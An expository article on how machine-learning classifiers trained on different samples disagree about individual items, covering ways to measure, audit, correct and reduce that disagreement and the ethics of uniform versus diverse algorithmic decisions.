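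The index tends to underestimate how often a fresh sample would change a label. Bootstrap classifiers vary around the original classifier, which itself differs by chance from the average of all possible classifiers, whereas a classifier trained on a fresh sample varies around that average. In the cut-off illustration with 420 training items, a bootstrap classifier would disagree with the original on about 1.6% of items, while two classifiers trained on separate samples would disagree on 2.3%. Comparing bootstrap classifiers with each other avoids this problem, at least for simple models.

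For ambiguity, Ganesh and colleagues use a Rashomon set that contains every model whose loss on the training data is at most ε. Then

ambiguity = (number of test items that two models in the set label differently) / (number of test items).

Conflict between models is measured on test items because the choice between models arises during training but has its effects when the model is in use. Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least two models in a set disagree, so it doesn't show how many models conflict. Suppose 100 classifiers each differ from all the others on a separate 1% of the items. Any two of them disagree on 2% of items, but ambiguity is 100%. The set of models also depends on one training sample, so ambiguity doesn't measure what would change with a new sample.

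All these measures use only the labels. Detavernier and De Bock also compare the probabilities from ten models trained on bootstrap samples, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest (1 bit for two classes) at a probability of 0.5. They take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all ten models give a letter a probability of 0.5, the result is 0, because the models agree that both classes are equally likely. If five give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but the result is 0.53 bits, which is the part of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model. Counting labels might not distinguish these cases, because the labels could be evenly split in both.

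### Retraining and scoring the whole population

A team with one labelled sample and an unlabelled population can estimate disagreement by following Riley and Collins's retraining steps. Riley and Collins score the retrained models on the development data, but the team can score them on the whole population instead.

1. Write down the entire training procedure, including feature selection, tuning and the choice of threshold, so that a program can repeat it. Riley and Collins illustrate why with a random forest trained on some of the patients and recalibrated on the rest. The average difference between original and bootstrap estimates was 0.045, compared with 0.019 for a forest trained on everyone. Most of the increase came from training on fewer patients, and the bootstrap could only reveal it by repeating the random split.

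2. Draw bootstrap samples and train a classifier on each, with a new random seed. Riley and Collins suggest at least 200. Ten can give a rough overall disagreement rate, as in Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments, but the share of ten classifiers that flag a given letter has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. With 200 classifiers, it is at most 3.5 points.

3. Apply every classifier to every item in the population, apart from those in the training sample, and record how many classifiers flag each item.

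4. Calculate the average disagreement. For each item, this is one minus the self-consistency that Cooper and colleagues use, or 2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1)) if k of B classifiers flag the item. The average over all items is the disagreement rate for a typical pair. Positive overlap needs a separate calculation for each pair.

5. Repeat the calculation for groups that matter, such as letters from each department or year, and separately for items that the deployed classifier flags. In one of Riley and Collins's models, the average instability of the estimated risks was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. They considered this gap too small to worry about, but expect larger ones where some groups have much less data.

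6. Label random items from the groups on which the classifiers agree and disagree.

The team scores the whole population, so it can count exactly how often any two of its classifiers disagree, even on rare kinds of letter. It is still uncertain how well bootstrap samples imitate new ones. Riley and Collins point out that the bootstrap examines instability only in the population the original sample came from. In small samples, an unusual item can also appear several times in one bootstrap sample and have too much influence.

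### Labelling items from each group

The million-item example shows what the last step can reveal. Suppose a team labels 300 random items from each of three groups:

| Flagged by | Items | True positives | Positive share | Likely estimate of the positives from 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 12,460 | 8,500 | 68% | 7,800–9,200 |
| Only one | 12,880 | 1,000 | 7.8% | 600–1,400 |
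| Neither | 974,660 | 500 | 0.05% | 0–9,700 |

An item that both classifiers flag is almost nine times as likely to be positive as an item that only one flags, but nearly a third of the items that both flag are still negative. If the team labels the A-only and B-only items separately, it can also work out each classifier's precision, which is 48% in the population, compared with 99% on the balanced validation set.

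The audit gives almost no information about shared misses. A sample of 300 from the last group contains 0.15 positives on average, so there is an 86% chance that it contains none. In that case, the rate of positives in the group could still plausibly be as high as 0.99%, or about 9,700 missed positives. The classifiers together flag 9,500 positives, so the team could not tell whether they catch nearly all positives or only about half. The team would need to label about 5,800 items from this group for a 95% chance of finding even one of its 500 positives.

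Overlap between the two lists can't replace these labels. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. The same calculation here multiplies the number of positives found only by A by the number found only by B, then divides by the number found by both. This gives 500 × 500 / 8,500, or about 29 missed positives, when the true number is 500. The method assumes that the classifiers miss items independently, but classifiers trained on similar samples tend to miss the same ones.

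Sampling unevenly makes better use of the labels. Wu and Resnick discuss using the classifier's scores to choose which items to label. One rule they include, Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. With 900 labels, this rule would assign about 630 to the items that neither classifier flags, and there would still be a 72% chance that none of those 630 is positive. Dividing this group further by score would help if most of the missed positives have scores just below the threshold, but positives unlike anything in the training sample may have very low scores.

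The usual confidence interval for the total is also unreliable here. When the last group's sample contains no positives, the estimated variance for that group is zero, even though the unsampled part of the group may contain some. With 300 labels per group, a nominal 95% interval for the total number of positives would contain the true value only about 80% of the time.

### What disagreement does to totals

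The difference between classifier A's count and classifier B's count is the number of items only A flags minus the number only B flags. In the million-item example, these numbers are equal, so the two counts match. The counts for single years or departments can still differ if the A-only and B-only items come from different years or departments.

The counts differ if one classifier flags most of the items they disagree on. Suppose B wrongly flags 2% of negatives instead of 1%. Accuracy on the balanced validation set would be 94.5% for A and 94.0% for B, a gap that few teams would worry about. In the population, A would flag 18,900 items and B would flag 28,800.

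The share of positives in the training sample can cause such a difference. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, explain that when an item's features give no information about its class, a probabilistic classifier can only return the prevalence in its training data. If one team's sample contains 20% positives and another's contains 50%, the second team's classifier will therefore assign higher probabilities to all the same vague letters.

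How a team counts a classifier's outputs can matter as much as which classifier it uses. Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, re-examined an index of economic policy uncertainty based on the share of newspaper articles containing certain keywords. They trained a logistic regression on 1,844 labelled articles and applied it to more than 1.8 million from the *New York Times*. Counting the articles it classified as positive gave a prevalence of about 20%, but averaging its probabilities gave about 40%. The index based on the averaged probabilities correlated at only 0.38 with the keyword index, although the regression was more accurate than the keywords on test articles (76% against 70%).

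The labels were part of the difficulty. When two people read the same article, they agreed 80% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.60. Keith and colleagues suspect that the classifier's totals were biased towards the prevalence in the training sample, which came from articles that already matched some of the keywords.

### Correcting a total with calibration

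A labelled sample can be used to correct a total for the classifier's mistakes. One way is to estimate the share of positives among flagged items and among unflagged items, multiply each share by the number of items in its group, and add the results. With several score bands instead of two groups, the estimated shares form what Wu and Resnick call a calibration curve. In the million-item example, about 47.6% of flagged items and 0.102% of unflagged items in a random sample of the population will be positive. The estimate is then 18,900 × 0.476 + 981,100 × 0.00102, or about 10,000 positives, which matches the true number.

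The same calculation with the balanced validation set would estimate the prevalence in the population at 10.9% instead of 1%, because 98.9% of flagged items and 9.2% of unflagged items in that set are positive. The calibration curve depends on the mix of classes, which the team deliberately changed when it balanced the set.

A different method assumes that the classifier's outputs within each class stay the same. If A flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives, then

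prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%.

This correction works with the balanced set, but it is sensitive to small errors. The team estimated the false-positive rate from five mistakes on 500 negatives, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected prevalence could therefore be anything from zero to about 1.7%. Igiraneza and colleagues use the full distribution of scores within each class instead of a single threshold, and their intervals include the uncertainty from both the validation data and the new dataset. Their method still assumes that the score distributions within each class are the same in the two datasets.

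Wu and Resnick show that when the distribution of scores shifts between months, the estimated change in prevalence is smaller if we assume a fixed calibration curve than if we assume fixed score distributions within each class. A more accurate classifier reduces the difference between the two estimates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that works for any classifier, however poor. It requires a random labelled sample that played no part in training. The team averages the classifier's predictions over the population, then subtracts their average error on the labelled sample:

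estimate = average prediction in the population − average of (prediction − true label) in the sample.

Suppose a team labels 1,000 random items from the million. On average, A wrongly flags 0.99% of them and misses 0.10%, so the estimate is 1.89% − (0.99% − 0.10%) = 1%. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". For a large population, its standard error is approximately the standard deviation of the errors divided by √n, where n is the number of labelled items. If the team ignores the classifier and uses only the labels, the standard error is the standard deviation of the labels divided by √n.

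In this example, using classifier A slightly widens the 95% interval, from ±0.62 to ±0.64 percentage points. A makes 10,900 mistakes in a population with only 10,000 positives, so its errors vary more than the labels do. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. With the best weight, about 0.48, the interval narrows to ±0.47 points.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of labels needed to estimate a mean falls by about R², the share of the variation in true labels that the predictions explain. A's predictions explain 42% of that variation in the population, so a team would need about 42% fewer labels for the same precision. Gains in practice may be smaller. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that improvements from the weighted method are often small or negligible, and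 notes that the quality of predictions usually varies between parts of a population.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three requirements of the original method. The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, the model must be trained on separate data, and every item must have all the features the model uses. Reusing training labels for the correction makes the classifier's errors look too small, so the interval is too narrow. If the chance of having a label depends on the true class in ways the features don't capture, every method they tested is biased, including one that uses only the labels.

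Setting aside labels for the correction leaves fewer for training. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a version that uses the same labelled set for both. They found it more powerful than splitting off part of the labels to train a model, and its confidence intervals typically varied much less.

### Design-based supervised learning

Labels don't have to come from a simple random sample if the team knows each item's chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use these chances in a method called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each item's label with a corrected value:

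corrected value = prediction + (true label − prediction) / chance of selection.

Items without a true label keep their prediction. The mean of the corrected values is unbiased as long as every item had a known, non-zero chance of selection. The method therefore suits the three-group audit, where an item flagged by both classifiers has a 300 in 12,460 chance of selection and an item flagged by neither has a 300 in 974,660 chance. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, for example to study whether one party's politicians write more posts of a certain kind.

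Egami and colleagues estimated prevalence in 17 text datasets, using a language model's labels and 100 human labels. On a dataset about misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate, but counting its labels gave a prevalence that was wrong by 9 points, and nominal 95% intervals based on those labels contained the true value only 0.6% of the time. Correcting the estimate with the human labels raised this to 96.2%. The typical error was then 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone, which is about the improvement that 35 more human labels would give. On a toxicity dataset where the language model was 56.6% accurate, the typical error after correction was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone.

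Teams can also use the labels they have already collected to choose which items to label next. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each item from all those still unlabelled, favouring items the model is uncertain about, and update the model as labels arrive. The estimate stays unbiased because every unlabelled item keeps a minimum chance of selection and the formula weights each label according to its item's chance of selection. On eight datasets, the method usually made better use of labels than an earlier one that considers items in a fixed order. Comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform random sampling, were mixed.

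### Why the individual labels stay the same

These corrections remove most of the training sample's influence on a total. They are unbiased for any classifier, so teams using A and B would both get the right prevalence on average, and the choice of classifier would mainly affect the width of the interval. But prediction-powered inference only subtracts an average error. In the million-item example, it reduces A's count by 8,900 but doesn't identify which of the 18,900 flagged items are false alarms or which unflagged items are positives.

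The corrected values in design-based supervised learning can't serve as individual labels either. If the audit finds a positive among the items that neither classifier flags, and the prediction for it was 0, its corrected value is 974,660/300, or about 3,249. That item represents thousands of unlabelled ones, nearly all of which are negative. Egami and colleagues say their method is not meant for tasks that require individual classifications. After any of these corrections, the totals for A and B could both be 10,000 positives while the two classifiers still give conflicting labels to 12,880 items.

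## What reduces disagreement, and what it costs

The most direct way to reduce disagreement is to train several classifiers and average their predictions, so that no single training sample decides a label. Bagging does this by training each classifier on its own bootstrap sample. Prastalo and Jablonka tested it on their nine chemistry datasets, where two ordinary networks disagreed on 8.0–21.8% of molecules. Bagging with five networks cut disagreement by 40–54% with no loss of accuracy. Training takes five times as much computing, and every prediction requires running all five networks.

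They also tested three methods that vary only a network's weights:

- A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks that have different starting weights but the same bootstrap sample.
- Dropout averaging uses one network and averages 20 predictions, switching off a random part of the network each time.
- Weight averaging combines the weights that one network had at different points in the second half of its training.

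The effect of these methods on disagreement ranged from a 22.3% reduction to a 12.5% increase. The table gives disagreement rates for the deep ensemble, bagging and twin-bootstrap, which Prastalo and Jablonka developed.

| Dataset | One network | Deep ensemble of five | Bagging with two | Bagging with five | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 16.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
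| CYP2D6 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Pgp | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| BACE | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| TADF | 12.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| BBB-Martins | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| BBBP | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| AMES | 15.2% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

These figures come from one split of the molecules into training and test sets. On two other splits, bagging with five networks cut disagreement by 35–62%.

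### Why averaging over samples worked better

Suppose a network's score for a molecule varies for two independent reasons. The training sample contributes a variance of S and the starting weights contribute W, so one network's score has a variance of S + W. The five networks in a deep ensemble share a sample, so averaging their scores leaves a variance of S + W/5. With bagging, both the sample and the starting weights differ between networks, so the variance falls to (S + W)/5. If most of the variance comes from the sample, a deep ensemble barely helps. It helped on MOF-thermal, where the starting weights caused almost half of the variance.

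By this reasoning, the spread of the predictions should fall by 1 − 1/√5, or 55%, with five networks and by 29% with two. Prastalo and Jablonka also tested bagging on three tasks where the network predicts a number, such as a molecule's solubility. The average difference between two retrainings fell by 55–58% with five networks and by 29–32% with two, very close to the theory. Label disagreement fell slightly less, by a median of 24% with two networks.

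But the experiment favours bagging, because all the bootstrap samples came from the same pool of molecules. Five bootstrap samples together contain more than 99% of that pool, so two bagged classifiers have learned from almost the same molecules. With enough networks in each, they would become practically identical. Two laboratories that collected their own molecules would not have this advantage. In the cut-off illustration, bagging would not help them at all, because each laboratory's bagged cut-off would stay close to the one learned from its full sample. The two laboratories' cut-offs would therefore differ about as much as before.

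Bagging can still reduce disagreement between classifiers trained on separate samples if the classifier is unstable, like a decision tree, because averaging smooths out abrupt changes. Cooper and colleagues provide a better test of this. They trained each random forest, which is a form of bagging, on a different bootstrap sample, much as each laboratory would use its own data. On the Taiwanese credit data, forests gave unstable predictions for fewer than half as many people as single trees did. For the chemistry networks, the benefit with newly collected molecules is unknown and probably smaller than 40–54%.

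A team also has to decide how many models to combine. For stacked models, expected disagreement is at most four times the error reduction from doubling the number of models, so Eaton and colleagues suggest doubling it until error on held-out data stops falling much. Their analysis treats the models as independent draws, for example with each trained on a fresh sample, but a laboratory with one small dataset can't provide fresh samples.

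### Training two networks to agree

Twin-bootstrap trains two networks together and penalises them for disagreeing:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples, one for each network.
2. At each training step, take a small batch of molecules from each sample and have both networks make predictions for both batches.
3. Calculate each network's error on the labels in its own batch.
4. Calculate how far apart the two networks' probabilities are on both batches, which requires no labels.
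5. Multiply this difference by a penalty weight, add it to the two errors, and adjust both networks to reduce the total.
6. After training, average the two networks' predictions.

With a penalty weight of zero, this is bagging with two networks. Prastalo and Jablonka tried six weights on BACE and chose the largest that kept accuracy within two percentage points of an ordinary network's. This was 300, the highest they tried, and they also used it for the other datasets. At this weight, agreement matters far more in training than fitting the labels. If the networks give a positive molecule probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty for disagreeing is about 40 times their combined error on the label.

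Twin-bootstrap takes about twice as much computation to train as one network, the same as bagging with two. It cut disagreement by a further 45% compared with two-network bagging (the median over the nine datasets), and it did better than five-network bagging on six of the nine. It also made short lists of molecules much more stable. On AMES, it raised the overlap between two lists of the ten highest-scoring molecules from 0.03 to 0.49, while five-network bagging raised it only to 0.09. Prastalo and Jablonka report the share of true positives only for the ordinary networks' lists, so it is unclear whether the more stable lists are as good.

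Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average because of a 7.1-point drop on MOF-thermal. On the other eight datasets, it rose very slightly on average. Retuning the penalty weight to about 15 restored the accuracy on MOF-thermal, but disagreement rose from 7.7% to about 12.5%, a little more than with five-network bagging.

The weight of 300 failed badly on pretrained models. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 61.8% for the image network that tells water birds from land birds. The chemical language model ChemBERTa lost roughly 10 to 18 points of accuracy, and its disagreement rate on BACE rose from 15.9% to about 26%. Disagreement can rise because the penalty only makes the two networks in a pair agree, and separately trained pairs can still learn different rules. Repeating the selection procedure for these models gave a weight of 10. With that weight, ChemBERTa's accuracy stayed within about two points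 of ordinary training, and disagreement fell by 1.3 to 5.4 points on all six datasets tested. For the bird images, disagreement fell from 11.1% to 5.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. A team that changes its type of model should expect to retune the weight, which takes additional computation.

One of Prastalo and Jablonka's tests suggests that the way the method varies the data, which they credit for its success, is only part of the reason it works. When they gave both networks the same bootstrap sample, the penalty still cut disagreement by an average of 5.3 points over 11 datasets, compared with 7.7 points for separate bootstrap samples. About two thirds of the reduction therefore didn't depend on giving the networks different data. The penalty may work partly by discouraging the networks from fitting accidental patterns, although weight decay, a common way of doing that, had no detectable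 effect on disagreement. Giving the networks samples with no molecules in common produced the largest reduction, 10.1 points, but lowered accuracy by more than five points on two datasets.

### Stable mistakes

Retrained versions of a classifier never disagree if they all give every input the same label. With a penalty weight of 300, ChemBERTa assigned nearly all BBBP molecules to the more common class, and disagreement fell from 4.7% to about 0.2%. Its accuracy was 78%, which is that class's share of the test set. Prastalo and Jablonka acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a model that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong.

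Reducing disagreement can make mistakes harder to find. If accuracy stays the same, classifiers that disagree less share more of their mistakes, so comparing them reveals fewer. On BACE, cutting disagreement from 16.1% to 9.7% at the same accuracy would raise the number of test molecules that both classifiers get wrong from about 34 to about 42, out of 242.

More accurate classifiers can reduce both problems. Lockfisch and colleagues compared 50 small networks with 50 larger ones of the same family on each of their medical image datasets. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger networks were 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement both changed by less than one point. The larger networks also disagreed about some images that every small network had misclassified, which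 made those errors detectable. But they disagreed about other images that the small networks had consistently classified correctly, so an overall improvement can still make the result less reliable for some patients.

### Choosing which items people should check

A team can also keep its classifier and have people check the labels most likely to change. Prastalo and Jablonka rank molecules by how often retrained networks disagree on them. With one extra retraining, checking the top 30% of the ranking caught 48–83% of label changes, depending on the dataset, whereas a random 30% would catch 30%. Using all ten retrainings for the ranking raised the share caught to 58–100%.

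The results for ten retrainings are too optimistic as a forecast, because the same ten networks supplied both the ranking and the label changes it was meant to catch. On the two brain datasets, the 100% means only that no more than 30% of the molecules changed label in the experiment. Another retraining could change the labels of other molecules.

Ranking molecules by a single network's uncertainty, with probabilities closest to 0.5 first, takes less computation than retraining. The top tenth of this ranking contained 21–47% of label changes, compared with 25–60% for the ranking based on retraining. However, the retraining figures appear to use all ten retrainings. A single extra retraining only separates the molecules whose label changed from the rest, and the order within each group is arbitrary. On MOF-thermal, the top tenth of such a ranking would contain about 19% of changes, judging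 by the 48% for the top 30%, compared with 21% for the ranking by the network's own uncertainty.

A hospital with 100,000 letters would have to read 30,000 of them to check 30%. It could instead read only the letters on which two classifiers disagree, perhaps 10,000.

### Leaving contested items undecided

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) propose a group of classifiers that labels an item only when a statistical test shows that the majority vote is unlikely to have come from coin flips, and otherwise abstains. At the usual 5% level, ten classifiers need a majority of at least nine to one, and twenty need at least fifteen to five. Five classifiers can never give a label, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time.

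The test guarantees that, for any item, the group has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most retrainings would give. Two groups are even less likely to return opposite labels. If retrained classifiers split evenly on an item, a group of ten returns each label only 1.1% of the time, so two groups return opposite labels about once in 4,300 tries.

Black and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, mostly about credit or medicine. Among single networks that differed only in their random seed, at least two disagreed on 4–57% of test items, depending on the dataset. Groups of ten or more never gave conflicting labels, but groups of ten abstained on 3–6% of items in six of the datasets and on 29% in German Credit, which has only 800 records. With twenty networks, these figures fell to 1–4% and 17%. Leaving out contested cases also improves accuracy on the rest. On German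 Credit, groups of ten were correct for 81% of the people they labelled, while an ordinary vote that labelled everyone was correct for 75%.

The finding of no conflicts excludes items that one group labels and another leaves undecided. The experiments also changed only the seed or a single training record, and a new training sample would probably make more items contested. On the COMPAS records, for instance, predictions for nearly a quarter of the defendants were close to a coin flip across resampled forests, so a group of forests would have to abstain on most of those defendants.

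Someone must then decide the remaining cases. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest automating only the diagnoses on which models largely agree and sending the others to medical experts. This may improve accuracy, but the outcome can still be partly arbitrary because two experts may also disagree about a difficult image.

### Training a new classifier to follow the old one

When a team updates a working classifier, it can train the new version partly to imitate the old one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, do this by replacing each training label with a mixture:

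target = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × old classifier's probability.

Suppose a letter is positive (true label 1) and the old classifier gave it a probability of 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the new classifier's target is 0.65. A smaller λ keeps the new classifier closer to the old one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for common measures of error, the most accurate classifier within a given average distance of the old one is a mixture of the true probabilities and the old predictions. Choosing λ therefore sets a limit on how much the predictions may change.

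In their main experiments, they trained an old classifier on 1,000 items, added another 1,000 and trained new classifiers on all 2,000. They then looked for the new classifier that disagreed least with the old one while being at least as accurate as one trained from scratch. On 24 datasets, imitation reduced disagreement by 20–96%, with a median of about a third. For example, disagreement fell from 6.3% to 4.4% on the Adult income data and from 52% to 29% on CIFAR-10. They chose λ using the test results, so a team that tuned it on separate data might see a somewhat smaller reduction.

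Cormier and colleagues earlier proposed imitating the old classifier only on items it got right, but this reduced disagreement less on all 24 datasets. Their method treats an old prediction of 0.49 for the true class as wrong, just like a prediction of 0.01, and so discards useful information about how uncertain the item is.

Imitation limits changes between versions, which is often what users of a product need. But the old classifier's labels still depend just as much on the first training sample. If that sample happened to lack some kind of letter, the new classifier partly repeats the resulting mistakes, even if its own sample includes such letters. If two hospitals each train a new classifier to imitate their own old one, the new classifiers may also keep disagreeing indefinitely.

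### Choosing and completing the training data

Data preparation affects how many conflicting models are acceptable. Ganesh and colleagues proved that harder training data leave fewer models below a fixed error limit, and they used this theorem to design methods for controlling that number.

One way to reduce ambiguity (the share of items on which at least two acceptable models conflict) is to choose which items to label next. The method trains 100 models on the items labelled so far and measures their confidence on the unlabelled ones. Labelling items that all the models are unsure about tends to reduce ambiguity, while labelling items they are all confident about tends to increase it. Ganesh and colleagues started with 500 to 2,000 labelled people and added 100 at a time. These two ways of choosing were consistently among the methods with the lowest and highest ambiguity, respectively, while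 accuracy stayed similar.

The other method compares five standard ways of filling in each missing value, such as using the average or the values of similar people. To reduce ambiguity, it picks the one that leaves a model least confident, and to increase ambiguity, it picks the one that leaves the model most confident. Ambiguity on the income data ranged from 14% to 24% depending on this choice. The method had more influence when more values were missing.

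But a value that makes a record harder to classify is no more likely to be the true one. Lower ambiguity also doesn't guarantee that two retrained classifiers will disagree less often. These methods are therefore most useful for choosing between ways of preparing the data that are otherwise equally defensible.

*Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) reports that methods for making a classifier treat groups more equally can leave more individuals with conflicting predictions, even when measures of accuracy and group fairness look good. Averaging several models made the predictions more consistent.

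### When many institutions judge the same people

Less disagreement isn't always better. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary refusal by a lender or employer usually doesn't wrong the applicant. In their view, a lender that turns away reliable borrowers fails to serve its own interests, but applicants have no general right to a better rule. Creel and Hellman allow exceptions, such as criminal justice.

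Creel and Hellman think the moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different ones based on the same data. One person may then lose access to most jobs or loans in a field for no good reason. They note that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same system to screen job candidates. Fairness tests may not reveal the harm, since error rates can be equal across groups while the same individuals are misjudged everywhere. They therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

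Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If they use the same classifier, 10% of reliable borrowers can't get a loan from either lender, compared with only 1% if the lenders' mistakes are independent. Separate classifiers trained on similar samples would fall in between. If the second classifier repeated 64% of the first one's mistakes, as the BACE networks did, both lenders would refuse the same 6.4% of reliable borrowers.

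*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines this harm mathematically and calls it outcome homogenization. For individuals, the definition is based on systemic failure, where every system fails the same person. The paper adds that rejection by every system can be justified, as when someone applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. Measuring the harm therefore requires judging which rejections are mistakes.

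There are also good arguments for consistency. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) points out that a platform will struggle to enforce one content policy if equally good classifiers would remove different posts. If nobody can distinguish correct, mistaken and arbitrary removals, the platform may remove far too much or too little without anyone noticing. In medicine, Lockfisch and colleagues warn that conflicting predictions can erode trust and lead to inconsistent treatment. An earlier review by Ganesh and colleagues cites research in which users strongly disliked deliberate randomness in automated decisions.

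Having many equally accurate models may not produce much useful diversity. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such models may not bring the benefits others expect, including less uniform outcomes and fairer decisions.

Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025) try to specify when consistency is preferable and when diversity is. According to Ganesh and colleagues' summary, they favour consistency when a question is factual or only one institution decides, even if the consistent answer rests on an arbitrary choice, and diversity when the question involves values or several institutions decide. By this test, a hospital searching its own letters for drug reactions should want consistent labels, while lenders judging the same applicants should want some variety.

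The two criteria can conflict, though. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a factual question, which favours consistency, but a patient may take the scan to several hospitals, which favours diversity. If the hospitals all use the same classifier, the patient will get consistent answers, but a second opinion will never correct a mistake in the first.
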